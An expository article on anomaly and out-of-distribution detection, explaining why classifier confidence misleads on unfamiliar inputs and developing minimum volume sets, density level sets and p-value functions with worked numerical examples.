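# Minimum volume sets and p-value functions in anomaly detection, and their use for flagging out-of-distribution inputs

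## The problem of recognising an anomaly from normal examples alone

Anomaly detection means deciding whether a new observation comes from the same source as a set of observations already accepted as normal. Banks use it to find fraudulent card payments, network operators to find intrusions, and manufacturers to find damaged parts. In most of these settings, normal examples are plentiful and anomalies are few or missing, so a detector has to learn what normal data look like and flag observations that differ. The same problem arises when a trained machine-learning model goes into use, because it will eventually receive an input of a kind absent from its training data.

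In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small neural network to sort images of handwritten digits into ten classes, 0 to 9, and then gave it images of printed letters. The network could only output a digit, and on average it assigned that digit a probability of 92 percent. For images of random noise, the average was 91 percent.

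Researchers still build classifiers that must choose from a fixed list of labels. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, trained a network on 6,000 emergency-department photographs of three conditions: hives, shingles and cellulitis. It correctly labelled 96 of 100 photographs from another hospital. As the authors point out, it would also give one of the three labels to a photograph of contact dermatitis or a drug rash. The test set contained no such photographs. Even within the three conditions, the network labelled one case of shingles as hives with a recorded probability of 100 percent.

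### Why a confident answer is not a sign of a familiar input

A classifier of this kind computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 10 and 7 give the first class a probability of 95 percent, and so do logits of −10 and −13, even if the second pair came from an input that matched neither class well.

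The resulting probabilities therefore assume that the image shows one of the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base their criticism of the field on this point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane shares some feature that separates them. The opposite error also occurs, because uncertainty about the label is different from unfamiliarity of the input. Li and colleagues found that classifiers are less certain about photographs with several objects, which may fit several labels, even though these photographs come from the same collection as the training data.

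Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks becomes arbitrarily confident on almost any input if the input is scaled up far enough. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, and needs only a mild condition on the network. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex pieces and acts as a linear function on each. As an input is multiplied by ever larger factors, it eventually enters one piece and stays there. From then on each logit changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the leading logit and the others widens without limit and the top probability tends to 1.

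The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but Hein and colleagues measured a similar tendency in them. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave pictures of house numbers an average top probability of 80 percent. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, added a logit for an extra class, designed to dominate the others as the input moves away from the training data, and proved that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from that data.

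The top probability is still of some use as a warning. In the digit experiment, it tended to be lower for foreign images than for real digits. When one digit and one printed letter were picked at random, the digit had the higher value about 85 percent of the time. However, Li and colleagues found that across a range of image classifiers, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, scores of this type also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. Asking a model that answers in sentences does not solve the problem either. *MedObvious* (2026) tested 17 models that take both images and text, asking whether a small set of medical images contained one that did not belong. The models' answers were unreliable, and several models described anomalies in sets that had none.

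### Why collected anomalies do not settle the matter

One remedy is to train a second classifier to recognise foreign inputs from examples, which works very well when the foreign kinds form a short, known list. Software that reads photographs of the retina sometimes receives chest X-rays or pictures of the outer eye by mistake, and *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes filters that separate retinal photographs from other images. Trained and tested on some 61,000 images, the filters reached accuracies between 98.5 and 100 percent. The foreign images in the external test were skin photographs, endoscopy pictures and ultra-wide-field images of the retina; the study counts the last kind as foreign because they are not standard retinal photographs. All three kinds had also appeared in training, so the result is good evidence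 that the filters work for a closed list but little evidence of how they would handle other kinds of image.

Li and colleagues tested the open case by training a network on keyboards and porcupines, plus an "anything else" class filled with cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans into the extra class, since these resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Hein and colleagues found the same limit when they trained a network to give low confidence on noise images and altered versions of them. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 80 to 26 percent on house numbers, but stayed at 76 percent on photographs of other everyday objects and animals in the same style as the training images.

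Examples of anomalies are often unavailable. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, give the example of detecting faults in industrial machines by sound. Hours of sound from healthy machines are easy to record, but faults are infrequent and a varied set of them is hard to assemble. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, describe this as the standard situation, in which labelled anomalies usually do not exist and any that do rarely cover every way of being anomalous. A few known faults can still improve a detector, but the next fault may be of a new kind, so the detector's target has to be defined from normal examples.

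### The task as a statistical test

Suppose that normal inputs come from a fixed probability distribution, called the nominal distribution, and let P0(S) be the probability that a normal input falls in a set S. When inputs are continuous measurements, the distribution usually has a density, f0, which gives probability per unit of length, area or volume. For a single measurement, the density is a curve, and the area under it over an interval is the probability that the measurement falls there. The standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is about 0.4 high at its centre, so an interval of width 0.1 there has a probability of about 4 percent.

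The detector has to work from n normal examples because f0 is unknown. The theory usually assumes that these examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, so that none carries information about another. Photographs of a thousand different patients may come close to meeting this assumption, but a thousand successive frames of one video do not, and they provide far less information than a thousand independent samples would.

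*Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs* (2015) treats the decision about a new input, η, as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, which the test keeps unless there is evidence against it, is that η has density f0. The alternative is that η has a different density, f1, which can be any density other than f0. In ordinary classification there would be training samples from both densities, but here there are none from f1.

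A detector accepts inputs that fall in a region A of the input space, called the nominal region, and flags the rest. Flagging a normal input is a false alarm, and accepting an anomalous one is a miss. The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability that a normal input falls outside A, so P0(A) = 1 − α. (Some authors use α for P0(A) instead.) The power is the probability that an anomalous input falls outside A, or one minus the miss rate.

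It is easy to eliminate either error alone. A detector that accepts everything raises no false alarms but has zero power, and one that flags everything misses no anomalies but also flags every normal input. The usual convention is to fix the false-alarm rate α in advance, often at 5 percent, and then seek as much power as possible. This order suits the problem because the false-alarm rate depends only on f0, about which the normal examples provide some information, whereas the power depends on f1, about which they provide none.

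Fixing α sets how many false alarms to expect from a given number of normal inputs. A clinic that submits 2,000 proper retinal photographs a day to a filter with α = 0.05 should expect about 100 false alarms a day, however many foreign images arrive alongside them. The share of flagged images that are truly foreign also depends on the filter's power and on how common foreign images are.

Given n normal examples and one new input η, the task is to choose a region A that holds a share 1 − α of the nominal probability, and to flag η if it lies outside A.

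### Anomalies, outliers, novelties and out-of-distribution inputs

The literature uses several names for what a detector looks for. An anomaly, in the strict sense, comes from a distribution other than the nominal one. An outlier is a rare draw from the nominal distribution itself. A novelty comes from a new region of a nominal distribution that is changing over time. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, where the nominal distribution is cats, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a cat of a newly created breed is a novelty. An out-of-distribution input is an input to a trained model that does not come from the model's training distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a selfie uploaded to a food classifier.

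Researchers use the terms "anomaly detection" and "out-of-distribution detection" inconsistently. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) reserves "out-of-distribution" for inputs that belong to none of the training classes, which would exclude a familiar object photographed in an unfamiliar way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) distinguishes the two by the data available, since out-of-distribution detection normally starts from labelled categories and anomaly detection from unlabelled normal samples. Ruff and colleagues consider the methods essentially the same whatever they are called, and use one word for all of them.

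The mathematics is the same because in each case the detector checks whether η lies where normal inputs rarely fall. But the names change how we score the answer. A LaPerm is a cat, so flagging it counts as a false alarm under the test above, even if the user is glad to know about it. If a LaPerm and a dog gave the same measurements, no rule based on those measurements could accept one and flag the other.

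### One false-alarm rate, infinitely many rules

Detectors with the same α can flag different regions. Suppose normal inputs are single numbers that follow the standard bell curve, and α is 5 percent. A detector could flag both tails, below −1.96 and above 1.96; only the upper tail, above 1.645; or only a thin strip in the middle, from about −0.063 to 0.063, where the curve is highest. Each rule flags one normal input in twenty on average.

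There are infinitely many other ways to flag 5 percent of the probability. One could flag a lower tail holding 1 percent and an upper tail holding 4 percent, or split the 5 percent in any other proportion. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) note in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, for any given α, there are infinitely many ways to divide the inputs into accepted and flagged.

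The rules differ in which anomalies they detect. The table gives their power against anomalies from three sources: a bell curve of standard deviation 1 centred on 3, the same curve centred on −3, and a narrow bell curve (standard deviation 0.02) centred on 0, as might come from a sensor stuck near its average reading. The last row is for a detector that flags one in twenty inputs at random.

| Rule, each with α = 5% | Anomalies around 3 | Anomalies around −3 | Anomalies stuck near 0 |
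|---|---|---|---|
| Flag both tails | 85% | 85% | 0% |
| Flag the upper tail | 91% | under 0.001% | 0% |
| Flag the central strip | 0.06% | 0.06% | 99.8% |
| Flag at random | 5% | 5% | 5% |

When the anomalies are high, flagging only the upper tail detects six percentage points more of them than flagging both tails, but when they are low it misses almost all of them and does worse than random flagging. Flagging the central strip is the only one of the four rules that is useful against the stuck sensor, although it seems counterintuitive.

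More normal data would not settle the choice, because all four rules would meet the 5 percent limit even if f0 were known exactly. A preference for one rule has to come from an assumption about where anomalies tend to fall. The common choice is to accept as normal the smallest region that holds the required share of the probability, known as a minimum volume set. For the bell curve, this is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. This choice fits the intuition that anomalies turn up where normal inputs are rare, but it fails completely on the stuck sensor. The problem is to determine which region a detector should flag, and what must be true of the anomalies for that choice to be the best one.

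## Minimum volume sets and density level sets

We need a rule for measuring size before we can call one region smaller than another. This rule is the reference measure, μ, which for continuous measurements is usually ordinary length, area or volume. A region's size differs from its probability. Under the standard bell curve, the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4 both have length 1, but the first holds 34 percent of the probability and the second about 0.13 percent.

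A minimum volume set is a region G that solves the problem

minimise μ(G) subject to P0(G) ≥ 1 − α,

where G can be any region with a well-defined size and probability. This is the definition in Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*. It puts no condition on shape, so the solution may have holes or consist of separate pieces.

A density level set is the set of points where the nominal density is at or above a chosen level γ:

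L(γ) = {x : f0(x) ≥ γ}.

If f0 is the height of a landscape, L(γ) is the land that stays dry when the water rises to just below γ. Level sets also have other names. O'Neill (2022), in *Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability functions*, calls the level set with the required probability a highest density region, and *Super-Level-Set Regression* (2026) uses the term "super-level set".

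A simple example shows the two definitions giving the same set. Let normal inputs be numbers between 0 and 1 with density f0(x) = 2x, so values near 1 are common and values near 0 are rare. The density is at least γ when x ≥ γ/2, so every level set is an interval [a, 1] with a = γ/2. This interval has probability 1 − a². For α = 0.05 we need a² = 0.05, which gives a ≈ 0.224 and γ ≈ 0.447. The detector accepts [0.224, 1], an interval of length 0.776, and flags anything lower. O'Neill gives the general rule that, for an increasing density, the smallest region with probability 1 − α runs from the α-quantile to the top of the range.

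### Where the idea came from

According to the history in *Minimum volume sets and generalized quantile processes* (Polonik, 1997), statisticians in the early 1970s estimated the centre of a sample by averaging the data inside a shortest interval, so that outliers would not distort the estimate. In 1987, Hartigan instead looked for the region C that maximises P(C) − λμ(C), its probability minus a penalty of λ per unit of volume, as described in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (Gao, Shan et al., 2025). When P is the nominal distribution, the solution is a level set of its density, because including a point raises the total if the density there is above λ and lowers it if the density is below λ.

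Einmahl and Mason (1992), in *Generalized Quantile Processes*, extended quantiles to several dimensions. On a line, the 95 percent quantile is the upper endpoint of the smallest half-line that contains at least 95 percent of the probability. Einmahl and Mason replaced the half-lines with a general class of sets, and Polonik studied in detail the case where a set's size is its volume. Scott and Nowak then derived error bounds for estimates from finite samples, whereas earlier theory had covered only the limit of ever larger samples. Clémençon and Sabourin (2026), in *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails*, call minimum volume sets "fundamental" to anomaly detection from normal data alone.

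### Why a level set is the smallest set for the probability it holds

The region [0.224, 1] from the example holds 95 percent of the probability, and so does the interval [0.158, 0.987], which leaves out 2.5 percent at each end. Going from the first to the second removes the strip from 0.987 to 1 and adds the strip from 0.158 to 0.224. Each strip holds 2.5 percent of the probability, but the removed strip is 0.013 long and the added strip is 0.065 long, because the density in the added strip is only about a fifth as high. The second interval is therefore longer than the first.

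The general proof applies the same reasoning to every exchange. Let L be the level set at some γ > 0, and let A be any region with at least as much probability as L. Then L∖A is the part of L outside A, and A∖L is the part of A outside L.

1. The overlap of A and L contributes equally to both, so P0(L∖A) ≤ P0(A∖L).
2. The density is at least γ everywhere in L∖A, so γμ(L∖A) ≤ P0(L∖A).
3. The density is below γ everywhere in A∖L, so P0(A∖L) ≤ γμ(A∖L).

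Together these give

γμ(L∖A) ≤ P0(L∖A) ≤ P0(A∖L) ≤ γμ(A∖L).

Dividing by γ shows that L∖A has no more volume than A∖L. Adding the volume of the overlap L∩A to both gives μ(L) ≤ μ(A). No region with at least as much probability as L has less volume, so L is a minimum volume set for the probability it contains.

O'Neill proves the same result for a single variable by showing that any set smaller than the level set has less probability. A level set is therefore also the most probable region of its size.

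Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets*, gives an exact formula for how much larger another region is. Ohn works with densities that depend on further variables, but the formula has the same form here. If L is the level set at γ and holds exactly 1 − α, then for any region A

μ(A) − μ(L) = [P0(A) − (1 − α)]/γ + E(A).

The first term is the extra volume due to A containing more probability than required, and it is negative if A contains less. The second term, E(A), is never negative. It comes from points that are in A but have density below γ, and points that are outside A but have density above γ. The interval [0.158, 0.987] has the required probability, so its first term is zero and all of its excess length of 0.053 comes from E(A).

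The factor 1/γ is also the rate at which the volume of the minimum volume set grows as its probability increases, as Polonik notes, so a lower false-alarm rate requires a larger set. In the example, raising the probability from 95 to 96 percent should add about 0.01/0.447, or 0.022, to the length. The exact increase is 0.024, because the density falls as the region expands.

### Every minimum volume set lies between two level sets

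The exchange proof leaves open whether a minimum volume set could be something other than a level set. Lemma 1 of Scott and Nowak settles this. If P0 has a density with respect to μ, there is a level γ such that every minimum volume set G of probability at least 1 − α satisfies

{x : f0(x) > γ} ⊂ G ⊂ {x : f0(x) ≥ γ},

where ⊂ means "is contained in". So G contains every point with a density above γ and no point with a density below it. For the proof, Scott and Nowak refer to Nuñez Garcia, Kutalik and colleagues (2003), in *Level sets and minimum volume sets of probability density functions*. The inclusions ignore sets of zero volume, since removing one point from an interval changes neither its length nor its probability.

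The lemma follows from the exchange argument. Let γ be the largest level whose level set has probability at least 1 − α. The points with density strictly above γ have total probability at most 1 − α. Let M consist of these points plus just enough of the points with density equal to γ to bring its probability to exactly 1 − α. The density is at least γ inside M and at most γ outside it, so M is a minimum volume set by the exchange argument. Any other region with probability at least 1 − α is larger than M if it includes a piece of positive volume where the density is below γ, or omits one where the density is above γ. A region with this much probability and the same volume as M can therefore differ from M only where f0 = γ, apart from a set of zero volume.

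This argument assumes that we can add exactly as much probability as we need, which may fail when single points have positive size. Suppose an input takes one of three values with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the size of a set is the number of values in it, and the required probability is 0.6. No single value is probable enough, so the first and third values together form a smallest set, even though the second value is more probable than the third. In the conference version of the paper, Scott and Nowak rule out such cases by also assuming that the minimum volume set exists and has exactly the required probability.

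When the points with f0 = γ have zero volume, the strict level set, the minimum volume set and the non-strict level set differ only by sets of zero volume. This is the case for f0(x) = 2x, where only one point has density 0.447. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (Clémençon and Thomas, 2017) assumes that the density is bounded and has no flat parts. Under these assumptions, each α has only one minimum volume set, and its probability is exactly 1 − α. If the density has a plateau at the level γ, minimum volume sets can differ in which part of the plateau they include.

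### A disc and two islands

Suppose normal inputs are pairs of independent measurements, each following the standard bell curve. Their joint density is f0 = e^(−r²/2)/(2π), where r is the distance from the centre. The density depends only on r and falls as r grows, so every level set is a disc. A disc of radius r has probability 1 − e^(−r²/2). For α = 0.05, the disc must have probability 0.95, so e^(−r²/2) = 0.05 and r = √(2 ln 20) ≈ 2.45. In d dimensions, the squared radius is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of d squared independent standard normal variables (Minini and Wasem, 2025, *A sampling method based on highest density regions*). If the measurements are correlated or have different spreads, the disc becomes an ellipse.

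The disc flags different inputs from those flagged by checking each measurement separately. The point (1.8, 1.8) passes both checks at ±1.96, but the disc flags it because it lies 2.55 from the centre. The point (2.2, 0) fails one of the checks, but the disc accepts it. Together, the two checks also flag 9.75 percent of normal inputs, nearly twice the intended 5 percent. Widening the limits to about ±2.24 corrects the rate, but the resulting square has an area of 20.0, against 18.8 for the disc, because it includes corners where the density is low.

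For the third example, suppose that a machine spends half its time in each of two modes. Its readings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on −4 in one mode and on 4 in the other. The density has two peaks and is very low between them. At α = 0.05, the minimum volume set consists of two separate intervals, [−5.96, −2.04] and [2.04, 5.96].

The detector flags a reading of 0, the overall mean, because the density there is about 0.00013, less than 1/200 of the density at the edge of the islands. A rule based on distance from the mean would treat 0 as the most normal reading, although the machine almost never produces it. The islands join only when α falls below about 0.007 percent, which lowers the density threshold to the lowest density between them.

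| Nominal distribution | Minimum volume set at α = 0.05 | Size | Level γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f0(x) = 2x on [0, 1] | [0.224, 1] | 0.776 | 0.447 |
| Standard two-dimensional Gaussian | disc of radius 2.45 | 18.8 | 0.0080 |
| Two equal humps at −4 and 4 | [−5.96, −2.04] and [2.04, 5.96] | 7.84 | 0.029 |

If the humps are unequal, the minimum volume set may leave one out. Suppose the machine is in the left mode 97 percent of the time and in the right mode 3 percent. The right hump then peaks at a density of 0.012. The minimum volume set is the single interval from about −6.3 to −1.7, where the density is at least 0.027. The detector still flags 5 percent of normal readings overall, as intended, but these include practically every reading from the right mode. The limit α applies to normal inputs as a whole, and the false-alarm rate for a rare kind of normal input may be far higher.

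### Why users specify a probability rather than a level

A user could in principle choose γ directly and accept every input with a density of at least γ. Scott and Nowak argue for choosing the probability 1 − α instead, because the density is usually unknown, which leaves little basis for choosing a level, and because 1 − α has a direct meaning as the share of normal inputs to accept. The levels in the table range from 0.008 to 0.447 even though the false-alarm rate is 5 percent in every row, so a level that suits one problem can't be used to choose the level for another.

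Their other reason is that the level depends on the unit of measurement. Replacing μ by cμ, for some constant c > 0, multiplies every volume by c, so the smallest region remains the smallest. But it also divides every density by c, because density is probability per unit of volume, so a fixed γ now selects a different set.

In the first example, let x be a length in metres. In centimetres, the same inputs run from 0 to 100 and their density never exceeds 0.02. The minimum volume set contains the same lengths, now written as [22.4, 100], but its density level is 0.00447. A user who kept the old level of 0.447 would flag every input. A uniform change of scale leaves the minimum volume set the same, but a transformation that stretches some parts of the space more than others can change it.

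Hyndman's *hdr_table* function follows the same order: the user enters a distribution and the required probability, and the function returns the density at the boundary. For a one-dimensional density, it also returns the endpoints of each interval, one row per interval, so the example with two equal humps would produce two rows.

### How the set differs from the support, a central interval and a convex hull

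The support, the set of points where the density is positive, corresponds to α = 0. A detector that used it as the nominal region would raise no false alarms. But for the two-dimensional Gaussian the support is the whole plane, so this detector would never flag anything. A level set at a positive level γ has finite volume, at most 1/γ, but the volume can grow without limit as α falls. For the Gaussian, the area of the disc rises from 18.8 at α = 5 percent to 28.9 at 1 percent and 43.4 at 0.1 percent.

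A central interval cuts the same probability from each tail. For a symmetric density with a single peak, such as the bell curve, it is also the minimum volume set. For f0(x) = 2x, the central 95% interval is [0.158, 0.987], which is not the minimum volume set because it excludes the values just below 1, where the density is highest. According to O'Neill, if a smooth density rises to one peak and then falls, the smallest interval with a given probability is the one with equal density at both ends.

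With two equal peaks, the central interval runs from −5.64 to 5.64 and includes the whole low-density region between them. Its length is 11.3, compared with a total of 7.84 for the two separate intervals around the peaks. Polonik uses this difference to test for multiple peaks. If two intervals can hold the same probability as one in clearly less total length, the distribution probably has more than one peak.

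The difference is greatest when the density is highest at both ends of its range and lowest in the middle, so that the minimum volume set consists of two separate intervals, one at each end. O'Neill ran four software packages on an extreme density of this kind, and one returned roughly the complement of the correct region. A detector that used this output as its nominal region would accept the rare values and flag the common ones.

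The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it, where convex means that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside. *Bridging Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Statistical Estimation via Constrained Matrix Convex Generators* (2026) lists the shapes of minimum volume sets for several noise distributions. The sets are convex for Gaussian and uniform noise, but can be non-convex and disconnected for a mixture of Gaussians.

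The convex hull of the two islands is the interval from −5.96 to 5.96. Using it as the nominal region would halve the false-alarm rate to 2.5 percent, but the detector would accept every anomaly between the islands. The convex hull of the training data has the same weakness. It always contains the mean of the data, so a detector built on it could never flag an input there, however rare such inputs are.

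## The p-value function

A nominal region classifies each input as normal or anomalous at one false-alarm rate. A detector that accepts [0.224, 1] flags readings of 0.22 and 0.01 alike, although the second is far more unusual. Clémençon and Thomas argue that the purpose of anomaly detection in practice is to rank observations by how abnormal they are.

The p-value function ranks inputs by giving each input η a number between 0 and 1:

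p(η) = P0(x : f0(x) ≤ f0(η)).

The p-value p(η) of an input η is the probability that a normal input falls where the density is no higher than at η. A small value means that few normal inputs are as unusual as η. The detector flags η when p(η) is at or below the threshold α.

The density f0(x) = 2x rises with x, so the points with density no higher than at η are those from 0 to η. Their probability is η², so p(η) = η². The reading 0.22 has a p-value of 0.048, and 0.01 has a p-value of 0.0001.

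For the two-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density falls with distance from the centre, so the points at least as unusual as a point η at distance r lie on or outside the circle of radius r. The disc inside has probability 1 − e^(−r²/2), so p(η) = e^(−r²/2). At r = 3 the p-value is 0.011, which means about one normal input in 90 lies at least that far out. The points (1.8, 1.8) and (2.2, 0) from the earlier example have p-values of 0.039 and 0.089, so at α = 0.05 the detector flags the first and accepts the second.

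In *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, Hyndman and Frazier (2026) compute the same number from the surprisal, −log f0(η), which is large where the density is low. Their score is the probability of a surprisal at least as large as the one observed. Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026) use the same rule in *When lookout sees crackle*. For a single normally distributed measurement, the score reduces to a test of how many standard deviations the measurement lies from the mean.

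Hyndman and Frazier simulated 990 readings from the two-humped distribution with peaks at −4 and 4, then added 10 anomalies near 0. At α = 0.01, four versions of the p-value rule detected between 87 and 96 percent of the anomalies on average, while a rule based on distance from the median detected none. In records of the Old Faithful geyser, the p-value rule flagged three eruptions of about three minutes that preceded waits of about an hour, a rare combination of two values that are not unusual separately.

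### The general form, with a likelihood ratio

The definition so far uses only f0. Zhao and Saligrama (2009), in *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs*, give a more general one, which also uses a density f1 for anomalies. They suppose that the new input has density (1 − π)f0 + πf1, where π is the share of anomalies, and test whether π is zero. Their p-value is

p(η) = P0(x : f1(x)/f0(x) ≥ f1(η)/f0(η)).

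The likelihood ratio f1/f0 is high at points that are much more typical of anomalies than of normal inputs, so the general form gives the fraction of normal inputs whose ratio is at least as high as the ratio at η. If f1 is uniform, the ratio is high exactly where f0 is low, and the formula reduces to the first definition. At a point where f1 is positive but f0 is zero, the p-value is 0 and the detector always raises an alarm.

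The choice of f1 can reverse the ranking. Suppose f0 is again the standard bell curve. If anomalies follow the same curve centred on 3, the ratio is e^(3x − 4.5), which rises with x. The p-value is the probability that a normal reading is higher than η, so the detector flags the upper tail. For the sensor stuck near 0, the ratio is highest at 0 and falls on both sides. The p-value is the probability that a normal reading lies closer to 0 than η does, so the detector flags readings near 0. A reading of 3 has a p-value of 0.003 under the first definition and 0.997 under the stuck-sensor version.

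When f1 is known, ranking by the likelihood ratio gives the highest power at every α, by the Neyman–Pearson argument. Below, p(η) follows the first definition unless f1 is specified.

### Why the p-values of normal inputs are uniform

If X is a random normal input, p(X) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, meaning that P(p(X) ≤ u) = u for every u between 0 and 1. This holds as long as the probability that two random normal inputs have exactly the same density is zero.

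1. Let Y = f0(X) be the density at the random input, and let F(t) = P0(x : f0(x) ≤ t). By definition, p(X) = F(Y).
2. Without ties, no single density value has positive probability, so F has no jumps. It rises continuously from 0 towards 1 and must equal u at some level. Let t be the highest such level.
3. If Y ≤ t, then F(Y) ≤ F(t) = u. If Y > t, then F(Y) > u, because t is the highest level at which F equals u. So p(X) ≤ u exactly when Y ≤ t.
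4. Therefore P(p(X) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ t) = F(t) = u.

Setting u = α shows that a detector that flags inputs with p(η) ≤ α has a false-alarm rate of exactly α. In the running example, X² ≤ 0.05 when X ≤ 0.224, which happens with probability 0.05 for a normal input. The same proof works for the general form, with −f1/f0 in place of f0. Ties can lower the false-alarm rate below α but cannot raise it above α.

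The proof assumes that the true f0 is known. When only a sample is available, a rank can replace the probability. In an example from *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), a test value below all nine calibration values gets a p-value of 1/10.

### One function for every false-alarm rate

The set of points with p(η) ≥ α is the minimum volume set of probability 1 − α. Since p(η) = F(f0(η)) and F never decreases, p(η) ≥ α exactly when f0(η) ≥ γ, where γ is the lowest level with F(γ) = α, so the set is a density level set. It has probability 1 − α because the p-value is uniform, and by the exchange argument no region with that much probability has a smaller volume. The rule flags points with p(η) = α even though they belong to this set, but without ties these points have probability zero.

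Both earlier regions follow from this. Solving η² ≥ 0.05 gives η ≥ 0.224, and e^(−r²/2) ≥ 0.05 gives r ≤ 2.45. Root, Saligrama and Qian (2018) note in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* that knowing p is enough to determine the minimum volume set.

The regions are nested, because any point with p(η) ≥ 0.05 also has p(η) ≥ 0.01. The p-value is the lowest false-alarm rate at which the detector flags the input. The detector flags the Gaussian point at r = 3, which has a p-value of 0.011, at α = 5 percent and accepts it at 1 percent. A user can change α without computing a new region.

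Clémençon and Thomas describe the same function as an overlay of sets, where p(η) is the share of minimum volume sets, across all probabilities from 0 to 1, that contain η. For r = 3, the sets that contain η are those with probability above 0.989. Scott and Kolaczyk, in *Annotated Minimum Volume Sets for Nonparametric Anomaly Discovery*, had also linked each observation to its own minimum volume set, to decide which observations to examine first.

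A score can match the level set at one false-alarm rate but not at others. *Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs* illustrates this with data from two overlapping Gaussian clusters. A score trained only to separate points with p-values above 3 percent from those below reproduced the level set at 3 percent, but its inner contours were just scaled copies of the outer one. Training on three bands of p-values instead of two gave a single score whose contours approximated the level sets at several false-alarm rates.

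### What the p-value does not measure

A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the input has a 99 percent chance of being an anomaly. That chance depends on π, the share of anomalies among all inputs, and π does not appear in the formula for p(η). Suppose f0(x) = 2x and anomalies are uniform between 0 and 1. The input 0.1 has a p-value of 0.01, a nominal density of 0.2 and an anomaly density of 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is an anomaly is

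π / (π + 0.2(1 − π)).

If half of all inputs are anomalies, this is 83 percent. If one in a thousand is, it is 0.5 percent.

The difference matters most when a detector checks many inputs. Hyndman and Frazier computed p-values for 29,240 French mortality rates, by year, age and sex. At α = 0.01 they expected about 292 false alarms even if nothing unusual had happened. They therefore kept an alarm only if at least three age groups of the same sex were anomalous in the same year. The remaining 309 alarms coincided with wars and epidemics.

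The p-value also differs from the density. The two-dimensional standard Gaussian has a maximum density of 0.159, at which the p-value is 1. The density f0(x) = 2x has the same value at x = 0.08, but the p-value there is 0.006. Changing the unit of measurement changes the density but not the p-value.

Only the order of the densities affects p(η). Goix (2016), in *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?*, gives 2f0 and f0² as scores that rank inputs the same way as f0. Clémençon and Thomas call ranking "much less ambitious" than estimating the density's values. An experiment by Hyndman and Frazier supports the claim that only the order matters. They drew 1,000 readings from the standard normal distribution but computed the surprisals from a different curve with heavier tails. For readings above 2.5, tail probabilities computed directly from the wrong curve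 were far too large. But the share of readings with a surprisal at least as high was close to the true p-value, because both curves fall with distance from 0 and so rank the readings identically.

This function is one of many maps to the interval from 0 to 1 that are uniform on nominal data, and Zhao and Saligrama call any such map a "p-value". In the running example, 1 − η² is another, since it is uniform whenever η² is. Flagging inputs with 1 − η² ≤ 0.05 also gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but it flags readings above 0.975, where normal inputs are most common. Its power against uniform anomalies is 2.5 percent, compared with 22.4 percent for η².

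The map 1 − η² is still the right p-value for some anomalies. If f1(x) = 3x², anomalies are concentrated near 1 even more than normal inputs are. The likelihood ratio is 1.5x, which increases with x, so the general formula gives 1 − η².

Hyndman and Frazier give another example in which two methods have the same false-alarm rate but flag different observations. They score pairs of gamma-distributed measurements with the correct density and with a normal density. Both densities flag the same number of observations but rank them differently. Unlike the normal density, the gamma density falls to zero as either measurement approaches zero.

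### Comparing scores without labelled anomalies

With labelled anomalies, one could compare scores by their receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot power against the false-alarm rate. Clémençon and Thomas propose the mass-volume curve for cases without labels. If a score is higher for more normal inputs, each threshold accepts the region where the score exceeds it. The curve plots the volume of this region against the nominal probability it holds, 1 − α, and a lower curve is better.

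The table gives points on the curves of three scores for f0(x) = 2x. All three are uniform on normal inputs, so they have the same false-alarm rates.

| Score | Inputs flagged first | Length at 50% | Length at 90% | Length at 95% | Length at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η² | low values | 0.293 | 0.684 | 0.776 | 0.900 |
| twice the smaller of η² and 1 − η² | both ends | 0.366 | 0.751 | 0.829 | 0.927 |
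| 1 − η² | high values | 0.707 | 0.949 | 0.975 | 0.995 |

No score can have a curve below the density's, because the density's accepted regions are the minimum volume sets. A strictly increasing transform of the density accepts the same regions, so it has the same curve. Clémençon and Thomas prove that, if the density is bounded and has no flat parts, these transforms are essentially the only scores that reach the minimum at every probability. They also show that the best curve is convex, because its slope is 1/γ, which rises as the region expands and γ falls.

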